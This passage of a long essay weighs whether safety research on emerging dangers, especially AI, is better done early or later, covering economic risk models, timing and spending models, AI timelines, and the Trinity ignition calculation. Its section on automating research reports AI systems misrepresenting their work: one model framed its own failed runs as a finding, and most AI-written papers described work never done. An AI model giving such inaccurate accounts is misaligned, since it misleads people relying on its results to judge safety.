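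Those conditions leave out whether recovery is possible. Nobody recovers from extinction, so a strategy of bouncing back can't apply to it. Wildavsky had made this point ten years earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner 1978), which describes a situation in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that case, they write, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They present this as the outlook of a society that has lost confidence in its institutions or feels threatened from outside, so they concede the logic but not that any actual technology is so dangerous.

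A defender of resilience can answer that irreversible disasters are no easier to predict than other kinds, and that the list of imaginable ones is also long. This is a fair objection to spending heavily on every frightening story, but a weaker objection to research, which is how people find out whether a danger is real and whether a remedy exists. Wildavsky's own choice depends on those two conditions. He mostly criticized rules that stop people from trying things, which a study of what might go wrong usually doesn't do. Researchers can also shorten the list by asking which failures would be irreversible, instead of which could happen.

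### Growing rich first

Wildavsky's belief that wealth brings safety has a more exact counterpart in economics. Some economists think pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air. They call this the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a curve of the same shape for inequality. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later joined by the economist Philip Trammell, argued that the danger of human extinction might also rise and then fall as the world grows richer, in an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

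In Aschenbrenner's model of 2020, the risk in each year goes up with consumption and down with the supply of "safety goods". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out the formula that replaced this in the 2025 version:

m = m̃ · C^ε · x^β

Here m is the risk of extinction per year, C is consumption, and x is the share of output that people consume instead of giving up to reduce risk. The constant m̃ sets the general level of risk, ε is how strongly consumption raises it, and β is how strongly giving up output lowers it.

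Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 1 and β is 2, and that people give up a growing share of their output as they get richer. In the table, output and risk are both 1 in the starting year.

| Output | Share consumed | Consumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 15% | 15 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 0.06 |

In the model, risk first doubles and then falls to a small fraction of its starting level, while consumption rises throughout. People give up more consumption to reduce risk because each addition to consumption improves their lives less than the one before, while a longer future becomes more valuable to them. Someone who consumes forty times as much as their ancestors would lose little by giving up some of that consumption to stay alive.

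Faster growth might therefore lower the total risk even if it raises the risk in the near term. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that every year before society turns decisively to safety carries some chance of disaster, so it may be better to get through those years quickly. For example, a century at a yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to a total risk of about 18%. If faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.3% but shortened the period to fifty years, the total would be about 14%. On this reasoning, a society might do better to invest in growth now and leave most of the spending on safety to its richer descendants.

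The yearly risk has to keep falling for this to secure the long future. If it starts at 0.1% and keeps falling by 1% of its value each year, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 90%. If it levels off at 0.01%, the chance of then going 10,000 years without one is about 37%, and that chance approaches zero over longer periods.

If Thorstad is right that the risk comes from technology and not from consumption, the danger could keep growing even if people consumed less. The 2025 formula partly answers this objection. Consumption is output multiplied by x, and technology raises output, so risk in the formula also rises with technology. But the curve still depends on a large β, meaning that giving up some consumption makes people much safer. Nobody has measured β for a technology that doesn't exist, and it might be small if a few people with modest equipment could cause the disaster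 however much everyone else spent on safety.

Thorstad also objects that real societies don't divide their resources optimally, which fits Shulman and Thornley's claim that the United States neglects safeguards whose benefits to Americans alone would justify the cost. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* is more favourable to these models and finds that the shift in priorities from growth towards safety seems consistent with the data. Such a shift is easier to believe for familiar dangers, where past accidents have shown people which safeguards to buy.

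*The Economics of p(doom)* adds that the curve depends on people recognising the risk and coordinating their response. In its example, people fix an advanced AI's values before they notice that rising consumption puts them in danger. The AI might then underestimate the danger and take no measures against it, however rich the world had become. One purpose of early research is to recognise risks, so the model can't be a reason to postpone all of it.

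The formula also includes no delay between giving up output and reducing risk. If the remedy depends on knowledge that takes twenty years to develop, a rich society that starts looking only when it feels rich enough will spend twenty years unprotected, and more money may not shorten the wait by much. The model is a reasonable argument for growth, but it supports delay only if a society can buy safety as soon as it needs it.

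### Leaving the work to better tools

The Human Genome Project took 13 years and cost billions of dollars. Laboratories can now sequence a person's genome in about a day for less than $1,000. A scientist in 1990 who needed one genome, but not soon, would have done well to wait. Somebody had to develop the better machines, but it didn't have to be that scientist.

AI has strengthened this argument, since later researchers may have AI systems that can do research, as well as better instruments. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated researcher for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. If such a system can do decades of safety research in a year, a decade of human work beforehand might add very little.

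Evidence from late 2026 shows that AI already speeds up at least some research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the conclusions quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate of that share as 80%. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, with little fully autonomous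 work so far.

The main index behind these findings covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any period compared with it look faster. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

METR also ran a small experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. METR assigned them at random to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from changing the model alone. However, much safety research has no simple measure of success like a script's speed.

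Tests of more open-ended work are less encouraging. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and graded the results as if employees had submitted them. The best two systems met 65% of the requirements on average, and the group would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The systems did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment, it limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

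In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short at a research group's ordinary work.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. According to Inc. Russia, none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the systems had not done. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the systems tested, and it agreed with human scientists on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Invented results would be especially harmful in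 safety research, where people may rely on them to decide whether to release a system.

These weaknesses may not last, so it would be unwise to plan on AI staying bad at open-ended research. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that, by OpenAI's own figures, AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's researchers still thought they were better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one was not at all sure this would remain true for long.

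Even so, better tools help only if they are ready before the danger appears. For risks from AI itself, the tools and the danger come from largely the same progress. If, at the old pace, a dangerous kind of AI were ten years away and learning to control it would take twelve, the means of control would be ready two years too late.

| Speed-up of AI development | Speed-up of safety research | Danger arrives after | Safety research finishes after |
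|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 years | 12 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 5 years | 6 years |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 5 years | 8 years |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5 years | 4 years |

Waiting works only in the last row, where AI helps safety research considerably more than it helps development. In the third row, five years' worth of safety research done before the speed-up would have left seven years' worth to do. The remaining work would have taken a little under five years and finished just in time.

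Nobody has measured the two speed-ups side by side. The existing evidence counts slightly against waiting, because AI helps most with work that is easy to check, and a system's safety is hard to check. iXBT reports that OpenAI staff who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind the latest models, while some of those who work on the first and largest stage said they had developed ideas jointly with an AI agent. That is a small sample from one company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He evidently does not expect safety to keep up by itself.

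The period in which AI is good enough to do safety research and not yet dangerous could also be short. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research there is close to fully automated by the end of that year. Extrapolations like this often fail. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that assessment. People may also fail to notice when the period is ending. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

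The argument for waiting is stronger for dangers that don't come from AI. If a threat is a century away and nothing is likely to bring it closer, researchers should probably leave most of the detailed work to successors with better tools. Biology is a harder case, because an AI system that helps one laboratory design treatments may also help another build harmful organisms.

### The evidence dilemma

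The International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar choice for governments. Its second edition, published in February 2026, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

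This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the speed of AI development makes it more pressing. By the time a study of one generation of models appears, companies may have moved on to the next, so a government that waits a year won't necessarily know more about the systems then in use.

The harm from acting early on a mistaken forecast depends on the action. A law can burden an industry for years and be difficult to repeal, whereas a research grant wastes some money and time, and the funder can decline to renew it. By Collingridge's standard of reversibility, research is among the safest things to do on limited evidence, and it is often the quickest way to improve that evidence.

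Waiting also doesn't guarantee that the evidence will reach the people who have to decide. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the public version of its November assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Governments and outside researchers therefore could not read evidence that already existed. KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removal made METR's work harder for others to check.

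## Which work to do early and which to do later

The best time to do research can depend on the kind of research. Testing a particular safety device decades before anyone knows what the dangerous machine will look like may be a waste, but training people who could later test whatever device turns out to matter probably isn't. One can therefore accept much of the case for starting early and much of the case for waiting, by applying them to different kinds of work.

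Toby Ord developed this view in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The view depends on a distinction between direct research, which is work on a specific danger or remedy, and capacity building, which expands or improves later work by training people, raising money or founding institutions.

### Five factors that change the value of early work

Ord's reason to delay work is that we are nearsighted about distant dangers. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then find that another risk or another part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she left a lot to luck, and someone who did the work later would have had a better chance of choosing the right problem.

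He gives four reasons to start sooner. One is course setting, which means finding out where a long effort should be heading and redirecting it. The gain depends on how much of the effort remains. If a field will work for thirty years and is training the wrong kind of specialist, a correction in year five improves twenty-five years of work, while the same correction in year twenty-five improves only five.

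Self-improvement covers anything that makes people or organisations better at their work for a long time and needs little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career because the graduate has longer to use it. Ord also counts better time management and political influence as self-improvement. For an organisation, the most valuable improvement may be one that makes it less likely to collapse.

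Early investment and recruitment increase the amount of work people can do later. Money that earns a few percent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can increase labour much faster for a while, because recruits bring in others, and Ord thinks an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Recruitment slows once the people easiest to persuade have joined. A movement that grows too quickly may also lose its original values or fall apart.

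Serial depth is the number of steps that people have to take one after another. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If a safety problem needs ten successive discoveries and each takes two years, the work takes twenty years, and hiring more people in year fifteen won't make up for a late start. Ord is less certain of this factor than of the others. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compared with the effort that might be wasted on the wrong problem.

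Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while growth or course setting now could produce ten times as much value. If both figures are relative to later research, an hour of early recruitment would be worth more than a hundred hours of early direct research. Ord doesn't derive either figure from data, but they would have to be off by a combined factor of at least a hundred for the two kinds of work to be equally valuable.

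He makes exceptions for some early direct research. It may show whether a risk is credible, or which part of it needs attention. It may make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, who will then do far more of the work. And a movement that never produces anything concrete will struggle to raise money or keep its members. In all these cases the research is worth doing early because of its effect on later work, even if it finds no remedy.

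Researchers can claim that almost any safety project would show whether a risk is credible, so the exception for such projects is broad. A funder could ask what later researchers would do differently if the project had the opposite result. If they would do nothing differently, the exception doesn't apply.

Ord's advice also depended on when he expected the risk from AI to arrive. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. He concluded that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away, which left plenty of time to recruit and train people first. If the danger came after ten years instead, a field that had spent those years recruiting would have many people but few research results to help them deal with it.

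### Preparing for a danger that might come early

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is a reason to do more direct research early. Many people will have a chance to work on a danger that arrives in fifty years, but only people working now can do anything about one that arrives in ten. If additional work achieves less as the total grows, a year of work on the early danger may do more good, even though that danger is less likely.

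How quickly the returns diminish depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows for a new danger. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt supposes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D, and that people solve it as soon as they have put in D units of work. Someone who can't even guess the order of magnitude of D might think it as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Their probability is then spread evenly over a logarithmic scale.

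If D lies somewhere between a and b, the chance that x units of work are enough is

P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

One more unit of work raises that chance by the slope of the curve:

P′(x) = 1 / (x · ln(b/a))

The logarithm in the second formula is a constant, so the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/x.

Suppose D lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. Every tenfold increase in total work then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. One more researcher-year raises that chance by about 1 in 920 if people will otherwise do 100 researcher-years of work before the deadline, and by about 1 in 9,200 if they will do 1,000.

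Here x is all the work that other people will do before the deadline, including work they haven't started. An extra year of work makes a difference only if the problem turns out to need more than x but no more than x plus one year.

The rule doesn't hold when people know something about how difficult the problem is. For example, if any solution must include 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, the first 999 can't solve the problem. Similarly, if a slow but reliable method exists, the work that completes it is worth far more than the rule implies.

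Cotton-Barratt also looked for logarithmic returns in real fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. US approvals of new drugs have followed a similar pattern. But Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number, found logarithmic returns only in mature fields. In young fields, returns followed the square root of effort, so the value of an extra unit fell more slowly than under logarithmic returns, in proportion to 1/√x, where x is the effort already spent. Research on an emerging technology's dangers is usually a young field, so this slower decline may apply to it.

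The Cotton-Barratt paper of 2015 uses the 1/x rule to compare two cases. In the "soon" case, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In the "later" case, it arrives 20 to 70 years away. The value of a unit of work aimed at "soon", divided by the value of a unit aimed at "later", is

(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

where p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant present work will turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness, and r is the total amount of work people will do before the deadline. The last ratio has "later" on top because more total work makes each unit worth less.

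By the median estimates, arrival "soon" was 0.22 times as likely as arrival "later", present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work aimed at an early arrival did about three times as much good as one aimed at a later arrival.

This first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later, which leaves out Ord's points about growth. Cotton-Barratt's second model takes the opposite extreme and assumes that work leads to more work, so that a 1% increase in the total done on a problem keeps the total 1% higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whatever the total, so the deadline no longer affects its value. But a single unit of work is a larger percentage of a smaller total, so it is worth more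 on the problem that has received less work so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so a unit of work is about one and a half times as valuable if it is aimed at a later arrival.

The table shows how both answers change when one input varies across the range of estimates and the others stay at their medians. Results above 1 favour work that prepares for an early arrival.

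| Input | Range of estimates | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at their medians | – | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Probability of "soon" relative to "later" | 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 26 | 0.51 to 5.1 |
| Relevance of present work, "soon" relative to "later" | 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 | Not used |
| Total work before the deadline, "later" relative to "soon" | 1.4 to 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 | Not used |
| Work already done, "later" relative to "soon" | 1 to 10 | Not used | 0.22 to 2.2 |
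| All at their extremes together | – | 0.12 to 153 | 0.17 to 17 |

Very few people supplied these numbers. Eight researchers gave estimates for the probability ratio, after a discussion, and five gave estimates for each of the other ratios. They all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and presumably shared many opinions. Cotton-Barratt notes that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

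In the first model, the only input that can reverse the answer by itself is how much more work the later problem will attract than the early one. If it will attract less than about three times as much, work for the later date comes out ahead. Assuming square-root returns shrinks the factor of ten to about 3.2 and the overall result to 1.04, which is practically a tie.

Cotton-Barratt concludes that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. The numbers don't seem to support a stronger conclusion. He also leans towards more work on early arrival, because people avoid work that could make them look silly. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, then in most of the other 99% of cases that chance will seem in hindsight to have been close to zero, so few people will spend twenty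 years working on it.

### How fast to spend money

Money is a very flexible form of capacity because a funder who saves it can decide later what to buy. Nearsightedness might therefore seem a good reason to save. Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate the right amount of saving in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published on 24 October 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is about as capable as people across nearly all mental work.

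In the model, a single funder has $4 billion for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on gaining influence over how AI develops. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5% a year. Spending has diminishing returns, so doubling the year's research budget produces only about 1.23 times as much new research. Influence loses half its value in under three years, while research loses about 3% of its value a year.

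Research and influence together determine how well prepared people are when AGI arrives. As preparation increases, the chance of a good outcome barely rises at first, then rises steeply, then levels off. A computer searches for the spending plan with the best average result across all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probability.

In the model, skilled researchers count as part of the stock of research, and community building can count as influence. The model therefore compares spending now with spending later, but doesn't show how to divide money between direct research and capacity building.

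The table gives the average share of the fund that the best plan spends each year from 2022 to 2030. Each date in the table is an assumed date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

| Assumed median arrival | Safety is easy | Safety is of medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

The table gives ranges for two of the hard cases because Cook and Corlouer quote slightly different figures for them in different places. They thought funders in this field were then spending at most 3% a year, and every figure is higher than that.

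A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. With enough time, a funder can let the money grow until it buys enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve, but saving achieves little if AGI is near.

Timing mattered most in the cases with early dates. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan improved the expected result by 39% when the median date was 2030 and the problem was of medium difficulty. The improvement was less than 2% when the median date was 2050 and the problem was hard, so a funder with that outlook would lose little by ignoring the calculation.

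A clear warning shortly before AGI would help a lot. If the funder learned the date six months ahead and could spend a tenth of the remaining money in that time, the expected result improved by 36%. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, it improved by 56%. The prospect of a warning slightly raised the best rate of spending beforehand, though one might expect it to favour saving.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Tristan Cook supplied the main estimates and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. He and Guillaume Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its poor treatment of research that the funder doesn't pay for, especially for late dates, when other people may have done most of the work.

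The starting sum went out of date within weeks. Cook based it on an estimate of $32.3 billion held by donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. In the model, a funder with a tenth of the money saves more at first and achieves 29% as much. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The more reliable conclusion is that saved money loses most of its use if the danger arrives first, and that nearsightedness has to be severe to make up for that.

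### Planning without a date

Ord returned to the problem in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), with a much nearer date in mind. He considers when transformative AI will arrive, by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that everyone should hold similarly wide estimates, because well-informed people disagree so much and none of them has good grounds to dismiss the rest.

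Even people known for expecting advanced AI early are less certain about the date than they sound. Daniel Kokotajlo led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. According to the distribution that Ord quotes, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

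When a technology could arrive at any point within a wide range of dates, people preparing for it should hedge. Ord recommends putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because society will be least prepared if the technology comes early. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. People who already specialise in AI safety may focus on it too much, and so pass over projects that need five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or rising to a senior post in government.

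Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports a more general version of the point from a July 2026 interview. The risk that AI arrives first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even half, but the project is still the better choice if it would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative.

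Ord has seen this happen. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. He also once worried that AI was too close for him to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but now regards the book as one of the best things he has done. However, these are successes he remembers, and a fair estimate of what slow projects achieve would also include the organisations that closed and the books that few people read.

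Ord's forecast changes the inputs to Cotton-Barratt's models. If "soon" now means the 20 years from 2026, Ord gives arrival in that period a better than even chance, so the ratio of probabilities is above 1 instead of 0.22. With the other medians unchanged, the first model would give more than 15 and the second more than 3, and both results would support work for an early arrival. But the other medians have probably changed too. If safety specialists already lean towards early dates, as Ord suspects, the early problem may no longer have received less work than the later one.

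### Whether early dates offer more leverage

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that later dates have several advantages, which people overlook when they assume that leverage is highest for the earliest dates. Many people assume this because, if AI arrives early, few others will be working on the problem and the danger will be greater.

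One analysis compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and its members would understand the problem better. But governments and other funders would also have had time to act, so there might be less risk left for the community to remove.

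MacAskill and Taylor add that preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the future that follows is good, a consideration they think others have neglected. They estimated separately how good that future would be, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. They multiplied the chances that a tiny group doesn't seize power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people don't go astray later. For 2035 Taylor's figures were 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 0.27.

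| Expected value of the future if AI doesn't take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

On these figures, work aimed at 2027 must reduce the risk of a takeover by about 30–50% more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once will manage this. They doubt funders can, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so they suggest funders focus on dates closer to 2035. For people who want to improve the future after a successful transition, they tentatively suggest focusing on 2045.

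The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of three to five, and MacAskill and Taylor say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. The low figures for 2045 come mostly from their view that China is more likely to lead in AI by then and that this would make extreme concentration of power more likely. A reader who doubts either judgement has little reason to prefer 2035 to 2045. The argument that a rescued future can be more or less valuable doesn't depend on these estimates, but without them it doesn't show which date to plan for.

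The main reply to Ord is that most people should still plan for early dates, even though the range of possible dates is wide. Less will have changed by then, so people can choose projects more accurately, and they tend to think more clearly about concrete, nearby situations. An early arrival is probably also more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. Someone who takes this view might give a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

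Researchers may also expect work that assumes AI will come early to remain largely useful if it comes late, and work that assumes it will come late to be less useful if it comes early. Delaney similarly argues in *What timelines to act on* that people who prepare for an early arrival will have time to change their plans if it doesn't happen, while people who prepare for a late one may not have time if AI comes sooner. But some work for a late arrival has to start early, because nobody can build a community or negotiate certain international agreements quickly.

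Oscar Delaney also shows that a person's level of pessimism can favor work on either early or late arrival dates for AI. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely may believe that it would happen mainly if AI came unusually soon, and so should work on early dates. If they think a catastrophe nearly certain, they may believe that people can succeed only with a long time to prepare, and so should work on late dates. As with the S-shaped curve in the spending model, an extra year of work does the most good where the outcome is in doubt. Delaney finds the reasons for early dates a bit stronger and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Ord's distribution, that date is between 2029 and 2038.

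Planning for powerful AI to arrive early can also do harm. An AI company may reason that the technology is coming soon anyway and that careful people should be the ones to build it. If the company then speeds up its development, everyone has less time to prepare.

### The inputs on which people differ

The probabilities are changing quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group's earliest previous forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

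Ord's 2038 estimate is for a different event, so the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. He told Wiblin in July that even if AI could replace the full range of human research skills, progress might level off as the problems got harder. Someone who agrees could expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 but slower change in the world. Someone who thinks automated research would quickly produce far more powerful AI should treat 2027 as close to the deadline.

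Suppose one project produces results immediately and another takes five years. Let p be the chance that AI arrives within those five years, in which case the slow project achieves nothing. Let k be how many times more the quick project achieves if AI arrives in that time than if it arrives later. The slow project is the better choice if, when AI arrives later, it achieves more than 1 + kp/(1 − p) times as much as the quick one. The table shows this threshold.

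| Chance that AI arrives within five years | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 | 41 |

Ord's probability is in the top row. At that probability, a slow project with ten times the impact easily passes, and so do many projects with less impact. The same project narrowly fails for someone who puts the chance at 50% and thinks early work has ten times the leverage. At 80%, it passes only if early work has little or no extra leverage. Two people can therefore agree on how good a project is and reasonably disagree on whether anyone should start it.

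The comparison also assumes that a quick project keeps its ordinary value if AI comes late, and people disagree about that too. Those who favour early dates expect most of today's work to carry over. Cook and Corlouer guessed in 2022 that only 1–30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. If the share is near the bottom of that range, the nearsightedness Ord describes is a serious problem, and slow projects that build general capacity look better than they do in the table.

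Ord and Delaney both recommend that people specialise. Staff at AI companies and officials in key government posts can achieve something soon, so they should plan for early dates, while a school student should usually plan for later ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Only the group as a whole needs to cover the full range of dates. It is hard to judge how far the present mix of work is from a good one, because Ord admits that he doesn't know the full range of work under way, and Delaney suggests that somebody should find out how the safety community divides its effort between early and late dates.

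## What can be learned about a danger before it exists

Whether people who study a danger early end up studying the wrong thing depends on the question they ask, though nearsightedness and the Collingridge dilemma both suggest that they mostly will. In 1942 physicists could calculate whether one bomb would set fire to the air, but nobody could have foreseen how nuclear weapons would shape the politics of the next fifty years. Biologists today know a fair amount about what kills ordinary bacteria and can ask whether it would work on mirror bacteria, even though they can't predict what anyone might want mirror bacteria for in 2050.

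### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Edward Teller reportedly made calculations suggesting that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. He took them to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes an account of the same worry in Germany, where Hitler disliked the thought of ruling a "glowing star".

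Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy, and the hotter the air, the faster its nuclei move. If fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to make it fuse, the reaction would spread like a flame. But very hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The question was whether, at any temperature, fusion would release energy faster than radiation carried it away.

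Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave an answer in a Los Alamos paper of August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the worst case, that two nuclei would fuse whenever they touched. This gave each nucleus an effective target area, or cross section, of 2 barns (a barn is 10^−24 square centimetres). The highest values found in experiments on how nitrogen reacts with smaller particles were about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all this energy stayed in place and heated the air.

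Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 120 billion degrees. That margin is uncomfortably small, since a fusion rate 60% higher than assumed would eliminate it, but the assumed rate was probably much too high. If the true cross section were also an eighth of a barn, the safety factor would be about 26.

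The hot region would also have to be large, or the fast nuclei would fly out of it before they reacted. The physicists calculated that the reaction could sustain itself only if a bomb heated a sphere of air at least 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take all the energy from fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel, and they thought at most 1% of a bomb's energy could go into such heating. Only about a kilogram of plutonium fissioned in the Nagasaki bomb. In a larger volume, radiation would hit electrons on its way out and carry off still more of their energy.

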